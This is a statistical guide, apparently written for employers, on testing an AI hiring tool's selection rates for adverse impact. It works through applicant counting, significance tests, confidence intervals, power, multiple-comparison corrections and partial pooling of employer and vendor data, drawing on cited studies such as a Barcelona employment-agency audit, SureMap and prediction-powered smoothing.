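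Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, looked at changes over both time and place. They trained models on earlier records from either Boston or Stanford to predict which heart-failure patients would die in hospital, then tested the models on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. They also tried to make the models fairer by giving small racial groups more weight or adding artificial patients.

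None of these methods consistently improved the models' ability to rank patients by risk within each group. Extra weight raised the share of deaths that some Boston-trained models identified by up to 3 points in some groups, but the gain disappeared when the researchers used a different cut-off. The results are especially uncertain for the smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, who had only 142 hospital stays in the test data. About 6% of those stays, or around nine, ended in death, so identifying one more death would raise the detection rate by about 11 points.

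Kumar and Rose also tested a risk equation that hospitals already use. It was at least 93% accurate, but it identified none of the patients who died in any racial group, so the gap in detection rates was zero. As in Puerto Rico, the groups had similar results because the model performed poorly for all of them.

### What carries over to hiring

The census studies are the closest to hiring because they compare selection rates. But they cover a broad sample of working adults, while an employer's tool assesses only the people who chose to apply. An advert or a referral scheme could change the mix of applicants more than moving to another state would. The pymetrics results come from real applicants and vary widely between positions, but most employers had their own models, so the results can't show how much of that variation came from the applicants and how much from the software.

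Hospitals know what happened to most patients, whether or not the model flagged them, but employers don't know how the applicants they rejected would have performed. An employer can therefore repeat the selection-rate comparisons with its own data, but not the full error-rate comparisons. Unlike patients having an X-ray, applicants can also tailor their CVs to suit a tool.

Changes of this size also matter more when the cut-off is strict. If a tool selects 50% of each of two groups, and one group's rate then falls by 3 percentage points, about the size of the change in the X-ray example, the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.94. If the tool starts by selecting 10% of each group, the same change lowers the ratio to 0.70.

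In the running example, the gap between White and Black selection rates is about 7 points wider at the employer than in the vendor's data. Several of the changes in these studies were at least a few points, so a real difference of that size is plausible, although chance could explain the whole difference.

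## Testing the employer's own selection rates

The employer's ratio of 0.70 comes from its own records, so the employer can test that figure directly. The arithmetic takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but deciding whom to count takes longer and can change the result more than the choice of statistical test does.

### Who counts as an applicant

Under EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers about the Uniform Guidelines, an applicant is someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job. A person who withdraws no longer counts. A proposed answer on internet recruitment would also require that the employer be filling a particular position, and that the person have followed the employer's procedures and shown interest in that position. In its example, a company finds 200 people in its CV database, and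 100 of them reply that they want the vacancy. All 100 are applicants, even though the company interviews only 25.

This definition would miss any gap that arose when the company picked the 200. If software did the picking, everyone else in the database had a chance of selection and lost it. An employer that wants to test the tool should therefore count everyone the tool scored or searched for that position, even if some of them are not applicants in the legal sense. Some records need a decision first:

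| Record | How to count it when testing the tool |
|---|---|
| A minimum requirement ruled the person out before the tool ran | Leave out, but include in the rate for the whole hiring process |
| The person began the assessment and gave up | Leave out, but compare drop-out rates between groups |
| The person applied twice for the same position | Count once |
| The tool rejected the person and a recruiter overruled it | Count as rejected |

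Drop-outs matter because an assessment could discourage one group more than another. The EEOC warns in its answers that an employer may have to justify standards that disproportionately discourage a group. Repeat applications add little information. For example, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Pymetrics stored each applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so a second application to the same model would normally get the same recommendation.

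The National Law Review points out that the EEOC's planned rescission of its guidelines would not change how other agencies apply them. The counting rules are sensible practice even if the guidelines are rescinded.

### Which stage to test

Under the Guidelines, if the whole selection process for a job has no adverse impact, enforcement agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each step. But a good final result is not a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White ones, but the US Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test's adverse impact.

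*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how much final hiring totals can conceal. It examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings recorded between September 2017 and September 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist by hand and send it to the employer. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. These shares imply that women's selection rate was about 0.93 times men's.

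The shortlists were less even:

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

The ratio was also low, at 0.77, for women aged 46 to 55. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points from matching to shortlisting.

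These figures describe the combined work of the platform and the analysts. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the two because the agency kept no record of which search terms the analysts used or whom the platform left out. The data also lacked qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the gaps. The gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but such tests overstate the certainty of the result because the same person can appear in many pairings. The reassuring total is also weak evidence, because the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent a shortlist.

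An employer testing a tool should first calculate the rate at which the tool recommends applicants from each group, then calculate the same rates for interviews and offers. If a gap between groups appears only at the interview or offer stage, changing the vendor won't close it.

### Which positions to combine

Selection rates should be calculated job by job, but small employers will be tempted to merge jobs to get a larger sample. This can create a false gap, as it did when merging employers. Suppose the 190 applicants in the running example had applied for two jobs:

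| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 60 of 100 (60%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Warehouse | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Merged | 75 of 150 (50%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 0.70 |

Both jobs pass the four-fifths rule. The ratio for the two jobs combined is lower because most of the Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get.

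The Mantel–Haenszel test combines jobs without this distortion. For each job, the analyst works out how many Black applicants the tool would be expected to select if it chose the same number of people without regard to race. In customer service, 16 of the 116 applicants were Black and the tool selected 68 people, so the expected number is 16 × 68 ÷ 116, or 9.4. The expected number for the warehouse is 6.8, which brings the total to 16.2. The tool actually selected 14 Black applicants across the two jobs. That shortfall of 2.2 is less than one standard deviation (about 2.6), so it is well within the range of chance.

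The test works best if any gap favours the same group in every job. If the tool favours women for one job and men for another, the differences cancel out, so the employer should look at each job's figures before combining them. It should also analyse jobs separately if the tool uses different models for them. For the rest of this section, the 190 people all applied for the same job.

### What period to cover

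Under EEOC's answers, an employer that makes too few selections in a year to judge adverse impact should keep collecting data until it can rule out adverse impact or the job has changed substantially. A group's low selection rate can amount to adverse impact if it continues over time, even if each year's numbers are small. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, agencies may infer adverse impact if the employer has not kept the data and a group is underrepresented in the job.

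Auditors often prefer recent data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, recommend that audits under New York City's law use only the past 12 months of data on hiring relevant to the city. The Barcelona results support using recent data. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a five-year average would not describe either year accurately. The gap narrowed partly because overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9%, but the ratio between women's and men's rates probably improved too.

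A 12-month limit would leave many small employers with very little data to test. They would do better to keep adding applicants while the model, the cut-off and the job stay the same, and to start a new count when any of these changes. They should also check the yearly figures for a trend. They should fix the end date in advance, because testing after every few applicants and stopping at a convenient result would make the test meaningless.

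### Finding out each applicant's group

The best source of demographic data is the applicant. The EEOC advises employers to tell applicants that they want the information for record-keeping and will not use it to decide who gets the job, and to store the form separately from the application. The employer should ask everyone at the same point, before any decision, so that a rejection cannot influence who answers.

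Many people will still leave the question blank. In Barcelona, 24% of records listed no gender. The employer can use the bounds described earlier for vendors' audits to calculate how far the missing answers could move the ratio. It should also compare the tool's selection rates for people who answered and people who didn't. If the rates differ a lot, the people who answered may not represent the rest.

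Some analysts instead estimate race from names and addresses. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It begins with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname, from census tables, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

probability of a group ∝ share of people with that surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in that area

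Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

This method distinguishes Black from White Americans less reliably than it identifies Hispanic or Asian Americans, because Black and White families share many surnames. It works poorly for Native Americans and people of more than one race, and a change of surname at marriage can cause errors. The surname tables are based on the US population, so they are of little use for applicants elsewhere.

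Errors in race labels usually make a gap in selection rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 35% for Black applicants, but 20% of the applicants labelled Black are White and 5% of those labelled White are Black. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the measured rates will be 49.3% and 38%, and the ratio between them will be 0.77 instead of 0.70.

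The errors can also exaggerate a gap. A White applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely to be mislabelled as Black, and if the tool penalises something common in that neighbourhood, such as a long commute, the error will lower the measured Black selection rate. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2019) analyses when each kind of distortion occurs. It shows that assigning each person to their most likely group can mislead, and proposes counting people fractionally instead, so that an applicant with an estimated 67% chance of being Black and 33% chance of being White counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. This still gives a biased result if selection depends on race among people with the same name and address.

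With only 40 Black applicants, inferring the wrong race for a few people could change the measured gap in selection rates by as much as the gap itself. Inferring race is more useful for a vendor with thousands of records, though not for New York City's audits. A small employer would do better to improve the form on which applicants report their race.

### Three tests of one gap

The employer's tool selected 75 of 150 White applicants and 14 of 40 Black applicants. The ordinary large-sample test, which gave the earlier figure of about 9%, has four steps:

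1. The overall selection rate is 89 ÷ 190, or 46.8%.
2. The standard error of the gap is √(0.468 × 0.532 × (1/150 + 1/40)), or 8.9 percentage points.
3. The gap divided by its standard error is z = 1.69.
4. Chance alone would produce a z at least that far from zero about 9.1% of the time. This is the p-value.

Training slides from NILG (2026), an American employers' group, round the usual threshold of 1.96 standard deviations to two. The result is below both figures.

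This test uses an approximation that is poor when numbers are small. A common rule of thumb is to avoid the test if any of the four expected counts (selected and rejected, in each group) is below five. The smallest here is 18.7, so the approximation is reasonable.

Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value without approximation. It treats the 89 people selected as a random draw from the applicants, 40 of whom were Black. In a spreadsheet, `=HYPGEOM.DIST(14,40,89,190,TRUE)` gives the chance that such a draw would include 14 or fewer Black applicants, which is 6.5%. The chance of a result at least as unlikely in the other direction, with 24 or more Black applicants selected, is 4.5%. The p-value is the total, 10.9%.

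Fisher's test usually has a false alarm rate well below the intended 5%, because the number of people selected can only be a whole number. As a result, it also misses more real gaps. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. The chance of exactly 14 is 3.5%, so the mid-p value is 10.9% minus half of 3.5%, or 9.2%.

All three tests agree here that the gap is not significant at the 5% level. They would have disagreed if the tool had selected one fewer Black applicant:

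| Test | p-value with 14 Black applicants selected | p-value with 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample z test | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Fisher's test, mid-p version | 0.092 | 0.042 |

The large-sample test is fine for most vendors' data and for larger employers. Fisher's test suits very small numbers, or a dispute in which the analyst must guarantee the false-alarm rate. It also suits an employer that always selects a fixed number of people, because the test assumes a fixed total. For an employer's internal checks on small samples, the mid-p version of Fisher's test is usually the best choice. Its false-alarm rate stays close to 5% on average, though it can occasionally be slightly higher.

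The employer should choose its test and its significance threshold before looking at the results. Otherwise, an analyst could get a significant result by deciding afterwards to look for gaps in only one direction, which halves the z test's p-value to 4.6%, or avoid one by choosing Fisher's test. The threshold need not be 5%. An employer that wants an early warning might reasonably use 10% and accept more false alarms. At that threshold, the gap in the example would be significant on the z test.

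### How uncertain the 0.70 is

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of ratios that are compatible with the data. The usual calculation uses logarithms, since a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit:

1. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/14 − 1/40 + 1/75 − 1/150), or 0.230.
2. Multiply that by 1.96 to get 0.452, and raise e to that power to get 1.57.
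3. Divide 0.70 by 1.57 for the lower limit, and multiply it by 1.57 for the upper limit.

The 95% interval for the ratio of Black to White selection rates runs from 0.45 to 1.10, so the tool could be selecting Black applicants at less than half the White rate or at a slightly higher rate.

The same calculation for the vendor's data gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.96, which lies entirely inside the employer's interval. A test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.44, assuming none of the employer's applicants are also in the vendor's pool. The employer therefore has no good evidence either that its ratio differs from the vendor's 0.84 or that the two are the same.

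The employer missed the four-fifths rule by only two applicants. EEOC's answers describe an even less stable result, in which an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies generally consider enforcement action inappropriate over such a result. The employer in the running example would need five such swaps to reverse its gap, so it can't use this reasoning to dismiss its result.

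A tool that treats both groups equally can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose its underlying selection rate is 50% for both groups, and each batch has 150 White and 40 Black applicants. The Black selection rate will be less than 80% of the White rate in about 12% of batches, and the White rate will be less than 80% of the Black rate in about another 8%. About one batch in five would therefore fail the rule.

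### How many applicants a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. With this employer's numbers, the z test has little power:

| True Black selection rate, if the White rate is 50% | True ratio | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 35% | 0.70 | 39% |
| 26% | 0.52 | 80% |

Even if the tool's true ratio were 0.70 at this employer, the test would miss the gap about three times in five, so a non-significant result here is not evidence that the tool is fair. EEOC's answers explain that the Guidelines rely mainly on the four-fifths rule because a significance test will often fail to confirm "even a large real difference" in a small sample.

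To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an employer needs about 390 applicants in each group. If White applicants outnumber Black applicants as they do in the example, it needs about 245 Black and 920 White applicants, or roughly six times as many as it has now.

An employer that wants positive evidence that its ratio of selection rates is good needs a different test. It could require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.80. If the tool selected exactly half of each group, the employer would need about 200 Black and 750 White applicants for an 80% chance of passing. If the true ratio were 0.84, like the vendor's, the employer would need more than 5,000 Black applicants, because 0.84 is so close to 0.80. Few employers will have that many, so most will need to combine their data with other employers'.

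### Testing many groups at once

Employers usually make more than one comparison. An employer that compares four racial groups with White applicants, for three jobs and at three stages of hiring, runs 36 tests. Even if neither the tool nor the recruiters produced a real gap, the employer should expect about two results to be significant at the 5% level by chance. An analyst who reported only the most striking result would therefore usually have a significant gap to report, even though none was real.

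The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used for the pymetrics data, is less strict. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. The correction flags the last p-value that is below its threshold and every one ranked above it. Here is how the two work with five tests:

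| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags only the first result, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both make real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, the employer's chance of detecting a true selection-rate ratio of 0.70 would fall from 39% to about 18%. A small employer should therefore choose one or two main comparisons in advance, based on the vendor's breakdown or on complaints, and test those without a correction. It can treat the rest as a search for problems and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to them. A result that is no longer significant after the correction may still be worth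 checking with next year's applicants.

An employer could also test too little. EEOC's answers do not require separate calculations for subgroups such as Black women, because the agency considers a procedure with no impact by race or sex unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. In Barcelona, the low ratio for women aged 46 to 55 appeared only when the audit combined sex with age. The Guidelines do not cover age. Employers should at least record these combinations, even when the groups are too small to test.

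### Why the largest gap looks too large

Many fairness reports summarise results for several groups with one number, such as the largest gap between any two groups or the lowest impact ratio. In small samples, that number tends to make a tool look worse than it is, because chance exaggerates some differences between groups and the number reflects only the largest one.

Suppose a tool's underlying selection rate is 50% for every group. With two groups of 40 applicants, the observed selection rates will differ by an average of about 9 percentage points by chance. With five groups of 40, the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 18 points, and the lowest impact ratio will typically be around 0.7. With five groups of 400, the average gap would be about 6 points.

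Lum, Zhang and Bower demonstrated this problem in 2022 in *De-biasing "Bias" Measurement*, both mathematically and in simulations. They showed that many common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Their remedy starts from the variance of the groups' rates and removes the part that sampling error contributes. In its simplest form, this is

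corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average of (rate × (1 − rate) ÷ (applicants − 1))

Chance alone can produce a gap in selection rates that looks serious. Suppose a tool selects 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 people from five groups of 40. The rates run from 40% to 60%, so the lowest is 0.67 times the highest. The variance of the five rates is 0.00625, and subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.00628 leaves essentially zero. The rates are therefore no more spread out than chance would make them if all five groups had the same underlying rate. In one real dataset, Lum and colleagues found that differences between groups that had seemed significant were no longer significant after their correction.

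A corrected variance of zero doesn't prove that the groups' true selection rates are equal, for the same reason that a non-significant test doesn't. The variance also combines all the groups into one number, so it could miss one badly affected group among several that the tool treats alike. An employer should report it alongside each group's selection rate and confidence interval.

The comparison in the running example mostly avoids this problem if the employer chose it in advance, because it involves only two groups and no search for the worst result. But the impact ratio compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and in a small sample that may be a tiny group whose rate is high by chance. If the tool had also selected six of eight Asian applicants, the other groups would be compared with that 75% rate, and the White ratio would fall to 0.67. The employer can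 avoid this by using its largest group as the reference in its main comparison and reporting the legal ratio separately.

The same bias can mislead an employer that compares the gap in selection rates by race with the gap by sex. The gap by race will usually look larger even if the true gaps are the same size, because there are more racial groups and some of them are small.

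## Combining the employer's data with the vendor's

The employer has two figures for the same tool. The vendor's 0.84 is fairly precise, but it describes other employers' applicants. The employer calculated 0.70 from its own applicants, a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 1.10. A weighted average of the two figures can be more accurate than either. The difficulty is choosing the weights, which depend on how much the tool's ratio varies from one employer to another.

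### What the Guidelines allow

Since 1978, the Guidelines have let American regulators consider the impact that a procedure had "when used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere" if an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable (29 CFR 1607.4(D)). A vendor's result at a different cut-off would arguably fail the "same manner" condition, and a result for a very different job would fail the "similar circumstances" condition.

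The provision gives no formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence. It also applies only to employers whose own figures look bad. A small employer with a ratio of 0.95 from 40 applicants has an equally unreliable figure, but the provision doesn't cover it. An employer that uses outside evidence only to explain away bad results will make its selection process look fairer than it is, so employers should decide to combine the data before they see their own ratios.

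Under the same paragraph, a low ratio may also not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. An employer that has recruited this way should also be wary of the vendor's figure, because other employers' applicants are a poor guide to its own.

The provision would no longer apply if the EEOC rescinded the Guidelines. OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring, has already removed references to them from its own regulations. The statistical case for combining the data would be the same without the Guidelines.

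### Whether employers differ at all

Suppose the vendor agrees to break down its pool, which turns out to contain four employers:

| Employer | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| B | 110 of 200 | 44 of 100 | 0.80 |
| C | 100 of 200 | 41 of 90 | 0.91 |
| D | 102 of 197 | 50 of 100 | 0.97 |
| Merged | 412 of 797 | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |

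The Mantel–Haenszel method, used earlier to test for a gap across jobs, can also estimate a single ratio for all four employers:

common ratio = sum of (Black selected × White applicants ÷ all applicants) ÷ sum of (White selected × Black applicants ÷ all applicants)

"All applicants" means the White and Black applicants at that employer. Employer A adds 35 × 200 ÷ 300, or 23.3, to the numerator and 100 × 100 ÷ 300, or 33.3, to the denominator. The totals for the four employers are 114.1 and 135.4, so the common ratio is 0.84. It matches the merged ratio because the four employers are about equally selective. In the earlier example, merging two fair employers produced a ratio of 0.54, but the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is 1.00.

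But the estimate assumes that one ratio fits everybody. If the ratios really differ, it is just another average. The usual check is the Breslow–Day test, which works with odds ratios (the odds of selection are the number selected divided by the number rejected). It has three steps:

1. Estimate one odds ratio for all the employers. Here it is 0.72.
2. For each employer, calculate how many Black applicants the tool would have selected if that odds ratio had applied there, keeping the total number selected the same. For employer A the answer is 39.7, and the tool actually selected 35.
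3. Square each difference, divide it by its variance and add up the results.

The total is 2.98. If all four employers had the same odds ratio, a total at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so the test provides no evidence that the odds ratios differ.

That is weak reassurance with so few employers. If the true ratios varied by a worrying amount (a "spread" of 0.15, explained below), a test like this on four employers of this size would detect the variation only about a third of the time. With hundreds of employers, the test may detect differences too small to matter.

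Using odds can also mislead. An impact ratio of 0.80 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.67 when the tool selects half of White applicants, but 0.78 when it selects a tenth of them. Employers with identical impact ratios can therefore fail the test because some are more selective than others.

### Measuring the spread

It is more useful to estimate how much the employers differ than to test whether they differ. The spread is the standard deviation of the employers' true ratios, measured on the logarithmic scale used earlier for confidence intervals. As with the corrected variance for groups, the analyst subtracts the part due to chance:

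spread² = variance of the observed log ratios − average of their squared standard errors

For the four employers this is 0.0205 − 0.0183, or 0.0022, which gives a spread of about 0.05.

If the typical ratio is 0.84 and the spread is 0.15, about two-thirds of employers have true ratios between 0.73 and 0.98. If the spread is 0.30, that range is 0.62 to 1.14.

Four employers are far too few to tell these cases apart, because a 95% interval for their spread runs from zero to roughly 0.5. With 40 employers of the same size and a true spread of 0.15, the interval would typically run from about 0.10 to 0.22, which is narrow enough to be useful.

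### Weighing the two figures

Partial pooling means estimating one employer's figure as a weighted average of its own data and other employers' data. With a spread of 0.15, the calculation for the running example is as follows:

1. Take logarithms of the two ratios. The employer's is −0.3567 and the vendor's is −0.1705.
2. Square their standard errors, which gives 0.0531 for the employer and 0.0045 for the vendor.
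3. Add the square of the spread to the vendor's figure: 0.0045 + 0.0225 = 0.0270. The vendor's ratio could be wrong for this employer because of sampling error or because this employer is different, and the sum allows for both.
4. The weight on the employer's own data is 0.0270 ÷ (0.0270 + 0.0531), or 34%. The vendor's data get the other 66%.
5. The weighted average of the logarithms is −0.233, which converts back to a ratio of 0.79.
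6. The standard error is √(0.0270 × 0.0531 ÷ 0.0801), or 0.134, so the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 1.03.

The interval is narrower than the employer's own. Other spreads give different answers from the same data:

| Spread between employers | Weight on the employer's data | Combined ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the true ratio is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.94 | 28% |
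| 0.15 | 34% | 0.79 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 0.75 | 0.52 to 1.07 | 64% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 0.72 | 0.47 to 1.09 | 70% |
| Employer's data alone | 100% | 0.70 | 0.45 to 1.10 | 72% |

The combined ratio drops below 0.80 once the spread exceeds about 0.13. Whether the best estimate passes the four-fifths rule therefore depends on the spread, which can be calculated only from the vendor's position-level results, not from the vendor's 0.84 or the employer's 0.70. As a rough guide, the standard deviation that pymetrics' researchers reported for their 60 models corresponds to a spread of about 0.11 before subtracting the variation due to chance, but another vendor's spread could be much larger.

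An employer whose vendor won't release a breakdown can still do the calculation for several plausible spreads and report the full range of results. It shouldn't choose one spread after seeing the results. The vendor has an interest in a low spread, because that gives its own figure more weight.

Two details can change the weights. If the vendor's pool already includes the employer's applicants, the analyst must remove them first, or they will count twice. If the pool contains only a few employers, their average may not be typical of the vendor's customers. With four equally sized employers and a spread of 0.15, allowing for this second problem raises the weight on the employer's own data from 34% to 38%, which barely changes the result.

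### SureMap: many groups and several clients

The calculation above covers one ratio. An employer that wants figures for every combination of race, sex and age, such as Black women over 40, has to make estimates for many small groups at once. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for several clients of one AI model who each want to know how it performs for such groups in their own data.

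For each group, each client supplies only the average result, the number of people and a measure of how much individual results vary. Clients may be more willing to share these summaries than individual records, which suits a vendor worried about confidentiality.

The method starts from a structured assumption about how groups differ, known in statistics as a prior. With sex and age, for example, a group's true average is the sum of five parts:

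group average = default value + shift shared by all groups + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of that particular combination

Women over 64 therefore share one part of their result with all other women and another with everyone else over 64. If the data contain only a few women over 64, the method relies more on those related groups. Each part except the default has its own spread. A spread of zero for age means that age makes no difference on its own, while a large spread lets age groups differ widely. The method needs four spreads for two characteristics and eight for three.

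Given the spreads, the estimate is a weighted compromise between each group's own average and what the structure predicts, as in partial pooling. The remaining task is to choose the spreads without knowing the true averages. Khodak and colleagues use a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, which estimates the total error from the data in hand. With errors measured in squared standard errors, it is

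estimated error = squared distance the estimates moved from the raw averages + 2 × total weight on the raw averages − number of groups

Suppose the averages of ten groups vary around the default by three times as much as chance would explain. Keeping the raw averages gives an estimated error of 0 + 20 − 10, or 10. Replacing them all with the default gives 30 + 0 − 10, or 20. Giving the raw averages two-thirds of the weight gives 3.3 + 13.3 − 10, or about 6.7, which is the lowest possible. A computer searches for the spreads that give the lowest estimated error, and the method doesn't need to set aside data for tuning.

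With several clients, the default value for each group comes from all the clients' data. The researchers first tried choosing the defaults by minimising the estimated error directly, but this worked badly with five clients or fewer. With a single client, the default became that client's raw average. They got better results by estimating the defaults with the same kind of structured prior.

They tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing the estimates with the averages in the full data. For a single client they used hospital records, census records and speech recordings. For several clients they used two collections:

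| Data | Clients | What the method estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census records | 49 states and Puerto Rico | Error rate of a California income model, by race, sex and age | About half the error of raw averages in a typical place, using a 10% sample |
| Speech recordings | 20 clusters of recordings with similar wording | Word errors of a speech recogniser, by sex and age | Between a half and less than a third of the error of raw averages in every cluster |

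In the single-client tests, SureMap clearly outperformed the other methods on the hospital and census data, especially for small groups. Those methods included a regression method designed for the same problem and a simpler one that pulls every group towards the average. On the speech data, SureMap did about as well as the simpler method. It needed data from only one other client to outperform the single-client methods, while other multi-client methods needed at least five clients in total on the speech data.

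In two of the 50 places in the census test, SureMap's estimates were worse than the raw averages. A simpler method improved on the raw averages in all 50, though usually by less than SureMap did. SureMap also lost its advantage when the researchers measured something with occasional extreme values, such as squared prediction errors.

None of these tests involved hiring or impact ratios. An employer could use SureMap to estimate selection rates by counting each recommendation as 1 and each rejection as 0, then calculate impact ratios from those rates. This seems reasonable when the rates are moderate. But SureMap assumes that individual results vary by the same amount in every group, which is less realistic when the tool selects 50% of one group and 3% of another. SureMap also suits vendors that sell the same model to many employers better than those that train a new one for each client, as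 pymetrics usually did.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

More recent work suggests that most of the improvement does not come from averaging across groups. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) studied how to evaluate an AI system in many categories when human grades are expensive. They combined a few reliable grades with cheap predictions for every case.

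Suppose an expert grades 100 of 1,000 job applications as qualified or unqualified, and a language model predicts the expert's answer for all 1,000. The model predicts that 60% of the 1,000 are qualified. Among the 100 graded applications, it predicts 62%, but the expert finds 55%. The model overestimates by 7 points there, so subtracting 7 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. Kawano and colleagues also adjust how much the estimate relies on the predictions, so that poor predictions do little to reduce its accuracy.

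They then apply partial pooling to the corrected figures, with the same kind of weights as before, but each category moves towards a value predicted from its own characteristics instead of the overall average. One version also makes related categories share more information.

The researchers tested this on two datasets where they knew every true answer. The first contained a language model's answers to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, with the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly as the prediction. The second contained 68,371 responses that people had rated from 1 to 100, in 63 categories. Here the predictions came from an AI judge and details such as the length of the response. The table gives the typical error when the researchers used only 10% of the answers or ratings:

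| Method | Benchmark, in percentage points | Ratings, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Corrected with predictions | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrected, then smoothed | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, then smoothed with related categories | 5.9 | 1.7 |

On the benchmark, pulling the raw figures towards a plain average barely helped. The biggest gains generally came from using each category's characteristics to choose the value its figure was pulled towards. Sharing more information between related categories helped on the benchmark, but it didn't help on the ratings when the predictions used both the judge and the response details, so an analyst can't assume that the more elaborate version is better.

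To choose between versions, Kawano and colleagues developed a validation step that needs no extra data. They divide each category's sample into five parts, fit a method on four of them and compare its estimate with the raw average in the fifth, repeating this for each part. The raw average in a fifth of the sample is very noisy, so the comparison makes every method look worse than it is. Their score corrects for this by estimating the noise and removing it. In the ratings data, the corrected score averaged 1.07 times the chosen method's true error, while the uncorrected score averaged four times the true error. Using either score led to about equally good choices of method, so the correction mainly helps an analyst judge whether the estimates are accurate enough to use.

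An employer already knows the tool's decision on every applicant, so it can calculate an impact ratio without predictions. It can still use the idea of pulling an estimate towards similar cases. If the vendor's positions most like the employer's have an average ratio of 0.78, the employer should combine its own 0.70 with 0.78 instead of 0.84. With the same weights as in the worked example, the combined ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.75.

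The predictions could also help with questions that take more work to answer, such as whether the tool turns away qualified applicants from one group more often. To use them this way, the employer must randomly choose which applications to grade, or at least know each one's chance of selection. In a separate experiment, Kawano and colleagues gave responses that users had rejected about twice the chance of being sampled as other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the confidence intervals became increasingly misleading. Performance reviews have the same problem because they cover only the people the employer hired.

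### When the employer is the exception

The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide the problem the employer is looking for, because an employer with an unusually low true ratio will get a combined estimate closer to other employers' ratios. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards "less disparity" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

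The effect can be severe with small numbers. Suppose the spread is 0.15 and the tool had selected fewer of the employer's 40 Black applicants:

| Black applicants selected | Employer's own ratio | Weight on the employer's data | Combined ratio | p-value for a conflict with the vendor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.70 | 34% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.74 | 0.11 |
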